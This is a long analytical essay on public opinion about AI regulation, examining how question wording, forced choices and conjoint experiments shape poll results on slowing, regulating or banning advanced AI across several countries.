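With only three workshops, differences between them could easily come from who took part, so the findings they shared are more useful evidence. Bellamy found that public acceptance depended mainly on whether people thought an experiment was controllable. Its scale and location, which scientists and regulators might have used to separate harmless tests from worrying ones, were poor predictors of concern. A conventional survey might never have revealed this, because its designers would probably have asked about scale and location. Survey designers can learn from small discussions that they have been asking about the wrong thing, though such discussions can't show how common an opinion is.

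### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The comparison with earlier technologies is weakest for the AI that people already use. About half of American adults use chatbots, whereas fewer than one in five Britons could define nanotechnology in 2004. Someone who has used a chatbot at work for a year can judge from experience whether it is useful, and is unlikely to change that opinion within minutes because a questionnaire raises a new point.

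However, experience of a product doesn't determine what people think of the technology behind it. GM tomato paste was on sale in Britain in 1996, and 50% of people opposed GM food that December. Shoppers could judge the paste's price and taste, but not how GM crops affected farmland or whether the companies that developed them could be trusted. Chatbot users are in a similar position when pollsters ask how AI affects jobs or the power of large companies.

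Transformative AI has more in common with the earlier technologies, because nobody has used it and respondents depend heavily on the pollster's description. But unlike many people asked about carbon storage, they can draw on chatbots, films and news stories, which may make their answers steadier without making them better informed. When people give similar answers about today's AI and far more capable AI, some may be applying a thoughtful general view to both, while others may be answering the question about far more capable AI as if it were about today's.

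An Information-Choice Questionnaire could help separate these groups, since it would make people consider the consequences of advanced AI before choosing a policy. It would be much harder to write than the Dutch one, because experts on carbon storage could estimate costs and emissions even if they disagreed about details. Experts on AI disagree about whether superintelligence is likely to cure diseases, put most people out of work or kill everyone, and about how soon any of this might happen. Averaging their views would hide the disagreement that respondents most need to know about. One solution would be for experts with opposing views to write separate lists of consequences. Researchers could then randomly assign respondents to read one list, the other or both. If people's choices depended mostly on which list they had read, the results would reflect the experts' views more than the public's.

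Information could also divide people over AI. Kahan's participants split along cultural lines over nanotechnology after reading balanced material. Democrats and Republicans currently differ fairly little in their general attitudes to AI, but this may be because people haven't yet connected AI with their wider values, rather than because they broadly agree. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that the public would stay united after learning more.

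Researchers could test whether transformative AI resembles the earlier technologies by interviewing the same people several times about a rule for AI in schools and a ban on superintelligence, randomly varying how each is described. If it does, answers about the ban should change more between interviews, and depend more on the description, than answers about the school rule.

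## Do people want AI regulated, slowed or banned?

Polls from autumn 2026 consistently show that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under binding rules, and that far fewer want development to stop. The size of each group is less certain because it depends on which answers pollsters offer. In one June 2026 survey, support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative offered.

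### From "too fast" to "stop"

In late September 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 randomly recruited adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. The pace was too fast for 64% and too slow for 8% (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% thought it was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast.

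Other pollsters' figures in 2026 range from 57% to 71%, partly because some let people decline to judge. The 57% comes from Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), where 15% chose "not sure". Leaving those people out gives

0.57 / 0.85 = 0.67

or 67%, close to AP-NORC's result. The 71% comes from an Economist/YouGov poll, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

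"Too fast" is a complaint about a trend and doesn't imply any particular remedy. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, fears losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone in his position might want retraining or a limit on driverless freight, and neither would slow the development of superintelligence.

The Quinnipiac University Poll came closer to a policy question in September by offering four views of what AI companies should do. It found that 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded from a poll that month that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

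A pause gets much more support when people don't have to choose it over something milder. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third must have supported both. Many people seem willing to accept a pause even though it isn't their first choice.

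A question with only two options can hide differences among people who choose the same one. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored a careful approach and two in ten favored advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The eight in ten could include people who want a few safety tests as well as people who want a ban.

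Support for regulation seems to survive hearing the case against it. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults, who were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation. Majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI that were before Congress. But the program had also told respondents about the dangers, for example that hostile actors might use AI to take down energy grids or seize control of weapons, so they no longer resembled the wider public.

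### The same voters, asked several ways

For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online in June 2026 and asked about similar policies in several formats. In one question, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed that companies shouldn't build AI "smarter than humans" until they can demonstrate that they can control it.

The AI Policy Institute also used forced choices, which make respondents pick one of two stated options, though here they could also say they weren't sure. *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. "Guardrails" meant mandatory safety measures and security standards for the most advanced models. The ban would outlaw systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Under "no regulation", developers would face no new rules and users would be responsible for any illegal activity.

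| Options offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No regulation or guardrails | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation or a ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| A ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

A campaigner could use this one survey to report that 82% of voters want companies to demonstrate control first, that 63% would choose a ban, or that 21% would choose one.

Acquiescence probably explains a small part of the gap between 82% and 21%, since only the first question asked people to agree with a statement. If a share *a* of respondents would agree with anything, then

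agreement among everyone else = (0.82 − a) / (1 − a)

There is no direct estimate of *a* for this survey. As a rough guide, YouGov asked people about nine possible causes of human extinction, including an alien invasion, and one in ten said they were concerned about all nine. If *a* is 0.10, agreement among everyone else is 80%. *a* would have to be 0.64 to bring agreement among everyone else down to 50%, and that is hard to believe.

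The proposals also differ in content. The statement is about AI smarter than humans, whereas the ban would cover anything more powerful than today's systems, perhaps including next year's chatbots. The guardrails in the survey would have to prevent AI from "evading human control". Someone who wants companies to demonstrate control before building superintelligence can therefore choose guardrails over a ban without contradicting themselves.

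That makes guardrails unusually attractive, because they are supposed to provide the main benefit of a ban without stopping development. One of the arguments for regulation in the AI Policy Institute's own report is that keeping AI under human control "remains an unsolved problem", but respondents didn't see that warning beside the guardrails option. Some of the 66% might have chosen a ban if they had known that the guardrails might not work.

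The alternative offered has the largest effect on the answer. The ban had 63% support when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was guardrails. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. The results fit a single ranking, with guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last. The 63% figure would be the better guide if Congress could only pass a ban or do nothing, and the 21% figure would be better if it could also pass mandatory standards.

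The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". The wording of these three doesn't bear that out, since the guardrails option mentions no cost, delay or extra bureaucracy. Other questions in the survey did spell out objections, and support was generally lower:

- 71% supported a bill requiring safety tests before release, when critics said it would slow innovation.
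- 59% supported government testing for national-security risks, when critics said it could give the government too much influence over companies.
- 55% supported shared international standards, when critics said that adversaries such as China would carry on without restrictions.

These are different policies, so the objections may not be what lowered support. A split-ballot experiment could test this by keeping the guardrails option the same but telling half the sample about a downside, such as slower progress on new medicines.

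### Data centres and the missing option

The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) also found that 57% of voters chose to allow no new data centres in their community when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative came with AI guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated data centres.

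The fall in opposition is harder to explain. The guardrails applied to the AI systems and included safety requirements, transparency rules and help for displaced workers. But Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, opponents of local data centres most often cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). None of the guardrails would lower electricity costs. Perhaps many opponents care more about AI than about electricity, or perhaps the word "guardrails" reassures people whatever it refers to. The phrase "no AI-specific rules" may instead have frightened people into choosing the ban in the first version, but that seems less likely because 65% opposed a local data centre when Quinnipiac asked without offering any alternative.

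The AI Policy Institute overstates its findings when it writes that majorities of both parties, 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans, "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures come from a question in which both options allowed data centres, so people who wanted none could not say so. When a ban was an option, 44% of Democrats chose guardrails and 44% chose the ban. Among Republicans, 54% chose guardrails and 29% the ban.

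### Whom do people trust to govern AI?

People who want oversight may still disagree about who should provide it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025 through the American Life Panel, which the research organisation RAND runs. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI at 6 or higher, and 48% gave it a 10. The question specified oversight by "a responsible entity", which made the oversight easy to support.

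The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems. Respondents chose one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose another answer picked one of the two partnerships.

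Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion, but it could equally express the opinion that none of these organisations deserves trust. That second reading would fit other polls. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans say they have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to handle AI well. Offering "not sure" and "I wouldn't trust any of these" as separate answers would show which reading is right.

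The question was also about who should run advanced AI, which is different from who should regulate it. Someone could want private firms to run the systems and a government agency to inspect them, much as airlines fly planes that regulators certify.

People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. In a statistical model that also included age, sex, income and views on competition with China, the coefficient was 0.208 for each point on the ten-point scale. The odds of choosing that partnership over "none of the above" therefore rose with each extra point by a factor of

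e^0.208 = 1.23

Someone who rated the need for monitoring at 10 had about 2.8 times the odds of favouring international control as someone similar who rated it at 5. For private firms, the odds were 9% lower for each additional point. These associations don't show that persuading people of the need for monitoring would make them favour international control.

The government gets more support when a survey offers only two options. The AI Policy Institute found that 62% preferred safety standards led by the government and 24% preferred standards led by companies. In the RAND survey, which also offered partnerships, the US government got only moderate support. Some of the 62% might well prefer a partnership if that were an option.

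### Does wording matter when the options stay the same?

In the earlier examples, the policy or the alternative changed along with the words. YouGov (2023) better isolated the effect of wording in a test in April 2023, soon after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development. YouGov first described the letter to 20,810 adults, including its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and asked whether they supported such a pause. It found that 69% did and 13% didn't.

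Critics suspected that mentioning only one side had raised support. A few days later, YouGov randomly assigned another 1,000 people to one of three versions of the question.

| Version | Support | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone | 57% | 22% |
| The original, with the letter's warning | 61% | 19% |
| The warning plus critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

In the third version, critics said the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that has large economic and social benefits. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. With about 333 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two versions is roughly 7 points, so the test rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one. The test also varied only the arguments around the question. All three versions offered the same short pause on "some kinds" of AI development, which people could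 support without giving up much.

The original wording got 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, a bigger difference than between any two versions of the wording. The letter was more recent news during the first poll. The second poll also asked about a pause after several questions about human extinction, and it surveyed only citizens. A small wording experiment run once can't measure the effects of changes like these.

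Two projects from 2025 and 2026 also used experiments, but neither isolates the effect of a policy's wording. The AI Policy Institute says it tested several ideas in multiple framings on split samples. It reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight framings, but these included voluntary versus required review, government testing for national security, and guardrails versus no regulation. These are different proposals, so the range mixes the effect of wording with real differences in what people want. The institute's toplines give no group sizes for these questions, so outsiders can't tell how many people saw each framing.

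The other project tested political messages. Blue Rose Research pooled experiments from January 2025 to March 2026 on more than 1,000 short videos, measuring how much each one increased support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI increased support more than videos on other topics. This helps a campaign choose messages, but a video can increase support for a party without changing what viewers want done about AI.

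### Putting a number on extinction

The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI threatening human survival, but far fewer people think extinction is likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI among their top two issues, which would be surprising if the 27% meant their answer literally and had thought it through.

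Question order seems to matter less than whether a poll asks about concern or likelihood. YouGov found 46% of people concerned about extinction from AI when it asked after a question quoting the open letter, and the same share in a later poll when it asked after more neutral questions. But naming a cause can raise concern. When YouGov asked about extinction in general, 43% were concerned, compared with 66% when it named nuclear weapons. Extinction from any cause is at least as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons, so these answers don't reflect a consistent estimate of the odds.

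The most extreme example comes from a 2023 survey on existential risk by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, brought it into a dispute about a later survey of AI experts. According to the post, the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million:

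0.05 / (1 / 15,000,000) = 750,000

The question was about extinction from any cause, so this isn't an estimate of the risk from AI. But the same difficulty would affect any poll that asks the public to estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe. Among 8 billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government could justify far more spending on prevention with the first figure than with the second.

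A researcher who co-wrote the later expert survey replied on the forum that this was a problem with measuring small probabilities, not an ordinary framing effect. That seems right. Many people may think only that extinction is very unlikely, and then have to turn that into a number. 5% looks small on a percentage scale, but the same probability looks enormous when it is written as 1 in 20 and listed next to the odds of a lightning strike. The second version both changed the format and added examples, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Neither median is a good measure of what the public believes, since most people probably have no numerical estimate.

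Experts also give inconsistent answers. The post's author cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the median date for human-level AI was 69 years later when the question was about "occupations" rather than "tasks". The institute's author objected that tasks and occupations aren't the same thing. Even so, it is hard to explain why machines that could do every task better than people would need another 69 years to do every job.

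### Polls with a purpose

Sponsors choose the questions, and many want a particular result. In *Polling as Propaganda* (March 2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accused the Democratic-leaning firm Blue Rose Research of presenting campaign material as research. Blue Rose doesn't appear to have published a reply, but readers can check most of the charges against its slides.

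ITIF is right about the main policy question. Blue Rose Research asked whether the government should help workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if" this limited technology companies' profits, or give companies incentives to innovate, "even if" they profited while eliminating American jobs. The first option hurts companies and the second hurts workers, so it's no surprise that 58% chose the first and 20% the second. The result doesn't show how many people would still choose worker protection if it made American companies fall behind foreign ones or raised prices.

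ITIF also objects to a political advertisement on the last slide, which claims that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. ITIF says no credible research supports that figure. Testing the advertisement shows whether the claim wins votes, not what people think when they haven't heard it.

ITIF's other criticisms are weaker. It says Blue Rose primed respondents by describing the economy as rigged before asking about AI. But according to the slides, Blue Rose asked about a rigged economy in a December 2025 survey and about AI in separate surveys in January and March 2026. Much of the language ITIF quotes is Blue Rose's commentary and not part of any question.

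ITIF also accuses Blue Rose of burying its most balanced result, that 44% are optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% are pessimistic, while promoting the finding that 69% think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. The same slide shows both results and a third that ITIF omits, in which 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic. ITIF calls the even split "actual public sentiment", but that result depends on question wording as much as the other two do.

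The AI Policy Institute has a stake in its results as well. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network saying that voters' concerns are "why we need AI legislation now". The June survey used opt-in panels supplied by the company Cint, so its stated margin of error of 4.2 points overstates its precision. The institute defends its methods by citing a 2023 test in which YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions and got similar answers. However, YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so both polls could share the same bias.

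The institute's results for young voters are probably less reliable, because opt-in panels attract people who falsely claim to be young. It found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, well below Pew's 55% for adults under 30, although the questions and age groups differ.

The best check on a sponsored poll is a similar question from a pollster with no stake in the answer. The 86% support for independent safety standards in the Quinnipiac University Poll suggests that the AI Policy Institute's majority for mandatory safeguards doesn't come from its sponsorship or its panel. No independent pollster has yet checked the institute's finding of 21% support for a ban. To do so, a pollster would have to offer a random sample the same choice between a ban and guardrails, and tell half the respondents that the guardrails might fail.

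## What do people choose when goals conflict?

A forced choice between two complete policies shows which one people prefer, but not which part of it led them to choose it. Voters who picked guardrails over a ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey may have been thinking about safety, useful new products, or who would write the rules. Researchers can separate such reasons with a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Market researchers have long used the method to learn what buyers want. It spread in political science after *Causal inference in conjoint analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) showed how to estimate the effect of each feature from people's choices.

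### How a conjoint experiment works

Suppose a researcher is studying two features of an AI rule: its purpose (safety or innovation) and its author (the government or companies). These combine into four possible packages. A computer draws two at random and shows them side by side, and the respondent chooses the one they prefer. The respondent repeats this several times with newly drawn pairs.

Because features are combined at random, safety packages include government rules as often as innovation packages do. If people choose safety packages more often, the popularity of government rules can't be the reason.

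Imagine that each package appears 100 times.

| Package | Times shown | Times chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, written by government | 100 | 68 |
| Safety, written by companies | 100 | 52 |
| Innovation, written by government | 100 | 47 |
| Innovation, written by companies | 100 | 33 |

The *marginal mean* of a feature is the share of packages with that feature that people chose, averaged over all the other features:

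marginal mean of safety = (68 + 52) / 200 = 60%

marginal mean of innovation = (47 + 33) / 200 = 40%

The *average marginal component effect* (AMCE) is how much changing one feature changes the chance that people choose a package, averaged over everything else:

AMCE of safety = average of (chance of choosing a safety package − chance of choosing an innovation package with the same other features)

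In the example, switching from innovation to safety adds 21 points to packages written by the government and 19 points to those written by companies:

(21 + 19) / 2 = 20 points

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) equals the gap between the two marginal means because each author appears equally often with each purpose. Imai (2020) points out in *Conjoint Controversy* that the AMCE averages over the package's other features, the rival package's features, and the respondents.

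The 60% is a share of packages, not the share of people who prefer safety. It includes pairs in which both packages were about safety, so one of them had to be chosen.

### Safety and innovation in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment on AI regulation in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from the survey company Dynata's online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

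Respondents compared proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, with the three areas shown in random order. A short paragraph introduced each area and described hopes and worries about it. The one on policing, for example, mentioned efficiency and security as well as bias, over-policing and privacy violations. Each proposal combined three features. Respondents chose between three pairs of proposals in each area, making nine choices in all.

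| What respondents read | One version | The other version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The purpose would be to strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| The actors developing the regulation would be | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would regulate AI at the | national level | international level |

For each pair, people said which proposal they preferred, and then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

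Safety influenced people's choices most. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal to strengthen safety than one to strengthen innovation (marginal means of roughly 56% and 44%). They also favored government authorities over technology firms, and international rules over national ones, by 3 points each.

The 12-point gap understates how people chose when safety and innovation competed directly. The survey software never showed two identical proposals, but both had the same purpose in three out of seven pairs, and purpose couldn't affect the choice there. In the other four out of seven, the gap was

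0.125 / (4/7) = 0.22

so people chose safety about 61% of the time and innovation about 39%. That is a clear preference, though well short of the 76% of American voters who put safety ahead of innovation in the September 2026 poll about Trump's AI policy. The conjoint attached other features to each side, which gave people reasons to choose innovation proposals even if they preferred safety.

There are also large differences between countries that the pooled figures do not show. In this table, a positive number is how many percentage points more often the first option in the heading won.

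| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0 |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| China | 1 | 10 | −4 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety, but the estimates for India and China are too small to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. Both estimates become significant without the survey weights, so a slight preference for safety is likely in both countries.

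Careless answering could have hidden a larger preference in India. An attention check told people to ignore what a long question seemed to ask and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and 53% of Indian respondents failed it. The weights also add uncertainty, because some of the few less-educated Indians in the sample counted as much as 17 average respondents. Neither problem explains the result for China. Chinese respondents passed the attention check more often than Germans or Americans, and they had the strongest preference of any country for government authority. They also agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, so they seem to want rules without caring much which of the two purposes the rules serve.

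Preferences varied less between uses of AI. The gap in favour of safety was 12 points for both the workplace and policing, and 14 for warfare. People had no clear preference between governments and firms as regulators of AI at work, but favoured governments for policing and warfare. International rules had their largest advantage, 5 points, in warfare, where one country's weapons threaten another's people.

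Richer and better-educated people had somewhat different priorities. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of the three. The first group's preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller, and its preference for government authority was 8.6 points larger. Officials and lawmakers mostly resemble the first group, so they could easily underestimate how much weight other people give to safety.

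Most of these preferences appear mild. The most popular combination (safety, government, international) averaged an estimated 4.8 out of 7, and the least popular (innovation, firms, national) averaged an estimated 4.5. Both fall between "neither support nor oppose" and "somewhat support". Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which they identify with the least popular combination, is out of step with the public. The evidence on safety supports that conclusion well, but Americans had no preference between national and international rules, and even the least popular combination averaged slightly above the midpoint.

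Every proposal in the experiment was a form of regulation. Respondents who wanted no rules, or who wanted nobody to build autonomous weapons, still had to choose one of the two proposals they were shown. So the results can't show how many people would support leaving AI unregulated or banning a system, and citing them as evidence for a ban on superintelligence would be a misuse.

Respondents also weren't told what they would give up by choosing "safety" or "innovation", such as a medicine delayed by a safety rule or more accidents under an innovation policy. They could therefore choose safety and assume that innovation would continue much as before. The 12-point difference shows that safety was the more attractive goal, but not how much innovation people would give up for it. Measuring that would require questions with specific amounts, such as months of delay in exchange for a number of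 accidents prevented, or a price in money.

### When the average and the majority disagree

Even a clear average effect doesn't show what most people prefer. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) proved in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the average marginal component effect (AMCE) can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even when every respondent answers rationally.

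Three imagined voters show how this happens. Ana and Ben care most about who writes the rules. They prefer the government, then an independent body, then companies. If two packages have the same rule-writer, they choose the one for innovation. Carla always chooses safety over innovation, and considers who writes the rules only if the purposes are the same. There are six possible packages, and the table shows how many of the other five each one beats for each voter.

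| Package | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, government | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Safety, independent body | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Safety, companies | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Innovation, government | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Innovation, independent body | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Innovation, companies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If two packages differ only in purpose, innovation wins by two votes to one. Yet the marginal means favour safety:

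safety: (13 + 8 + 3) / 45 = 53%

innovation: (12 + 7 + 2) / 45 = 47%

Carla always chooses safety when the packages have different purposes. Ana and Ben prefer innovation, but this affects their choices only when the packages have the same author. Their preference therefore has less effect on the average than Carla's, even though they are two of the three voters.

Abramson and colleagues made the same point with an example about candidates for office, which Imai reproduces. Three of five voters prefer men to women within each party but care more about party than sex. The other two prefer women and care more about sex than party. The AMCE favours women by 1/15, or about 7 percentage points, even though most of the voters prefer men.

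In 2023, Kirk Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied that this property is useful in a measure of elections. Real candidates and policies differ in many ways at once, so a preference that people would readily set aside should count for little. They interpret the AMCE as the average change in vote share from changing one feature. In the example, a party that knew nothing about its rival's package would expect to win a larger share of the vote with safety than with innovation.

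However, a larger average share of the vote doesn't always mean more victories. If the three voters settled each of the 15 possible contests by majority, innovation packages would win nine and safety packages six, because Ana and Ben would outvote Carla whenever she disagreed with them. Imai concludes that both sides describe the AMCE correctly and disagree only about what quantity is worth knowing, which depends on the application. A party choosing a manifesto may well want the expected vote share, but someone who claims that "most people prefer safety" needs to know the share of people who prefer it.

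Abramson and colleagues also offer a method for calculating limits on that share, and the same reasoning applies to the seven-country experiment. Suppose everyone has a firm ranking of the eight possible proposals and always follows it. Each proposal can be paired with seven others, four of which differ from it in purpose. Someone who puts purpose first chooses by purpose in all four of those pairings, and so contributes a gap of 4/7, or 0.571. Someone who puts purpose last chooses by purpose only in the one pairing where nothing else differs, and so contributes 1/7, or 0.143. The average gap in the experiment was 0.125.

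The share of people who prefer safety is smallest if all of them put purpose first and everyone who prefers innovation puts it last:

smallest share = (0.125 + 0.143) / (0.571 + 0.143) = 38%

It is largest in the reverse case:

largest share = (0.125 + 0.571) / (0.571 + 0.143) = 97%

Neither extreme is likely, since either would require a nearly perfect link between what people prefer and how much they care about it. But the pooled average alone doesn't prove that a majority prefers safety. About one pair in seven, or some 18,000 choices, should have differed only in purpose. Counting those choices separately would give better evidence, because it would show how often people choose safety when the options are otherwise the same.

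### A test against real votes

People may also choose differently in a survey than when the choice is real. Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Yamamoto tested this in 2015 using past votes from some Swiss municipalities, which had decided by secret ballot whether individual immigrants could become citizens. Voters had received a leaflet describing each applicant's background. The researchers compared the votes with survey experiments in which Swiss citizens judged imaginary applicants described by the same characteristics. The version in which people compared two applicants side by side came closest to the real votes. On average, its estimate of how much a characteristic mattered was within about 2 percentage points of the effect in the ballots.

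This is impressive, because we might expect people to hide their prejudices from a researcher. *International climate adaptation assistance*, a later conjoint study in Switzerland, suggests one reason the method works. Respondents weigh several characteristics at once, so they don't have to admit which one decided their choice.

But the Swiss voters were making a familiar kind of decision, and their leaflets contained much the same information as the survey. No country has held a comparable series of votes on packages of AI rules. In a real referendum, campaigns would argue for months about what "international" regulation meant and who would pay for it. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* gives further reasons for caution, including that hypothetical situations simplify real ones and that intentions predict behaviour less well when acting on them is risky.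 The Swiss test therefore makes it more believable that conjoint choices resemble votes on clearly described options, but it provides little evidence about how people would vote on options they barely understand.

### Choices with stated costs

An older conjoint experiment, *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022), described the consequences of AI more concretely. It surveyed 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, China and India in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Respondents saw five pairs of algorithms and had to choose which one in each pair to prohibit. The algorithms varied in seven ways, including the risk of unemployment for people like the respondent, the creation of new jobs, the use of personal data and discrimination.

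The table shows how much four of these characteristics raised the chance that people would prohibit an algorithm, in percentage points, compared with a harmless or neutral version.

| Characteristic | Germany | United Kingdom | Chile | China | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk of unemployment | 15 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Takes data without consent | 22 | 14 | −3 | 9 | 8 |
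| Discriminates | 17 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The samples averaged fewer than 190 people per country, so the smallest effects could be due to chance. The participants were volunteers from online panels, and those in India were mostly urban, educated men. The Indian figure for unemployment is for a "somewhat high" risk.

People in every country weighed gains as well as losses. In Germany, the promise of new jobs reduced demand for a ban by about as much as the threat of unemployment increased it. Ehret also estimated how people would judge an algorithm that created jobs and threatened none, but took data without consent, discriminated, weighed human interests against money and was impossible to understand. Germans would still prohibit it more often than average.

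Ehret's experiment has the same limitation as Lundgren and Tallberg's, in reverse. Respondents had to prohibit one algorithm and permit the other, so the results can't show how many people wanted to ban both or neither. Both studies found that Germans and Britons reacted more strongly to potential harms than Chinese and Indian respondents did, although the questions differed and the samples were more than six years apart. Ehret suggests that people in richer countries pay more attention to values such as privacy. But Lundgren and Tallberg found weaker concern for safety in China than in South Africa or Brazil, so income can't be the whole explanation.

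Fathom took a simpler approach to drawbacks. It first asked Americans to rate twenty principles, then attached a drawback to them. Its polling firm questioned 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable standards remained the top priorities across party lines after respondents saw the drawbacks.

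Some of those drawbacks were easy to accept. Accountability came with the words "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and many people would consider that the purpose of accountability. The survey also included drawbacks that fall on respondents, such as higher costs for taxpayers, which are a harder test. But respondents rated each principle before they saw its drawback and then rated it again, and someone who has just called accountability essential may be reluctant to back down a few minutes later. A split-ballot experiment, with the drawback shown to only half the sample, would avoid that problem.

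The either/or questions produced more disagreement. Support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) fell sharply when Fathom said explicitly that the United States would give up some control. This fits the conjoint, in which Americans didn't favour international rules even though the proposals didn't mention giving up control. But an earlier question in the same survey had raised the possible loss of national sovereignty, which may have influenced their answers. Fathom's respondents were also split over whether companies should have to verify that AI is safe for children before launching it or be allowed to launch it sooner and monitor it afterwards.

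The split over child safety is the more useful finding for legislators, because they have to decide whether a product can go on sale before the checks are complete. Fathom's *New Poll* presented the survey as evidence of support for independent experts while state lawmakers were considering bills on independent verification. Because respondents were divided on timing, general support for verification may not extend to every such bill.

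### Does the exercise reveal preferences or create them?

Few people have had to weigh safety against innovation in police software. When asked to in a survey, they may discover a priority they already had, or they may make one up because they have to answer. Psychologists call the second kind a constructed preference. It isn't random, because the person has a reason for it, but a different set of options might have produced a different reason.

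In *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, An and Zhu (2026) registered an experiment to test whether making trade-offs changes what people say they value. They planned to ask 2,000 people to rate the importance of efficiency, safety and privacy in traffic management on a scale from 1 to 9. Most would then choose twice between AI traffic systems that differed in all three respects, while a control group of 200 read a neutral description. Everyone would then rate the three values again.

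Suppose people choose a safer system that collects more data, then rate privacy lower than they did before. They may have realised that privacy matters less to them than they thought. Or they may have lowered their rating to justify their choice, as the study's title suggests. The study collects the second rating straight after the choices, so it can't show which explanation is right. Asking people to rate privacy again some weeks later would help, because the lower rating should last longer if it reflects a real discovery.

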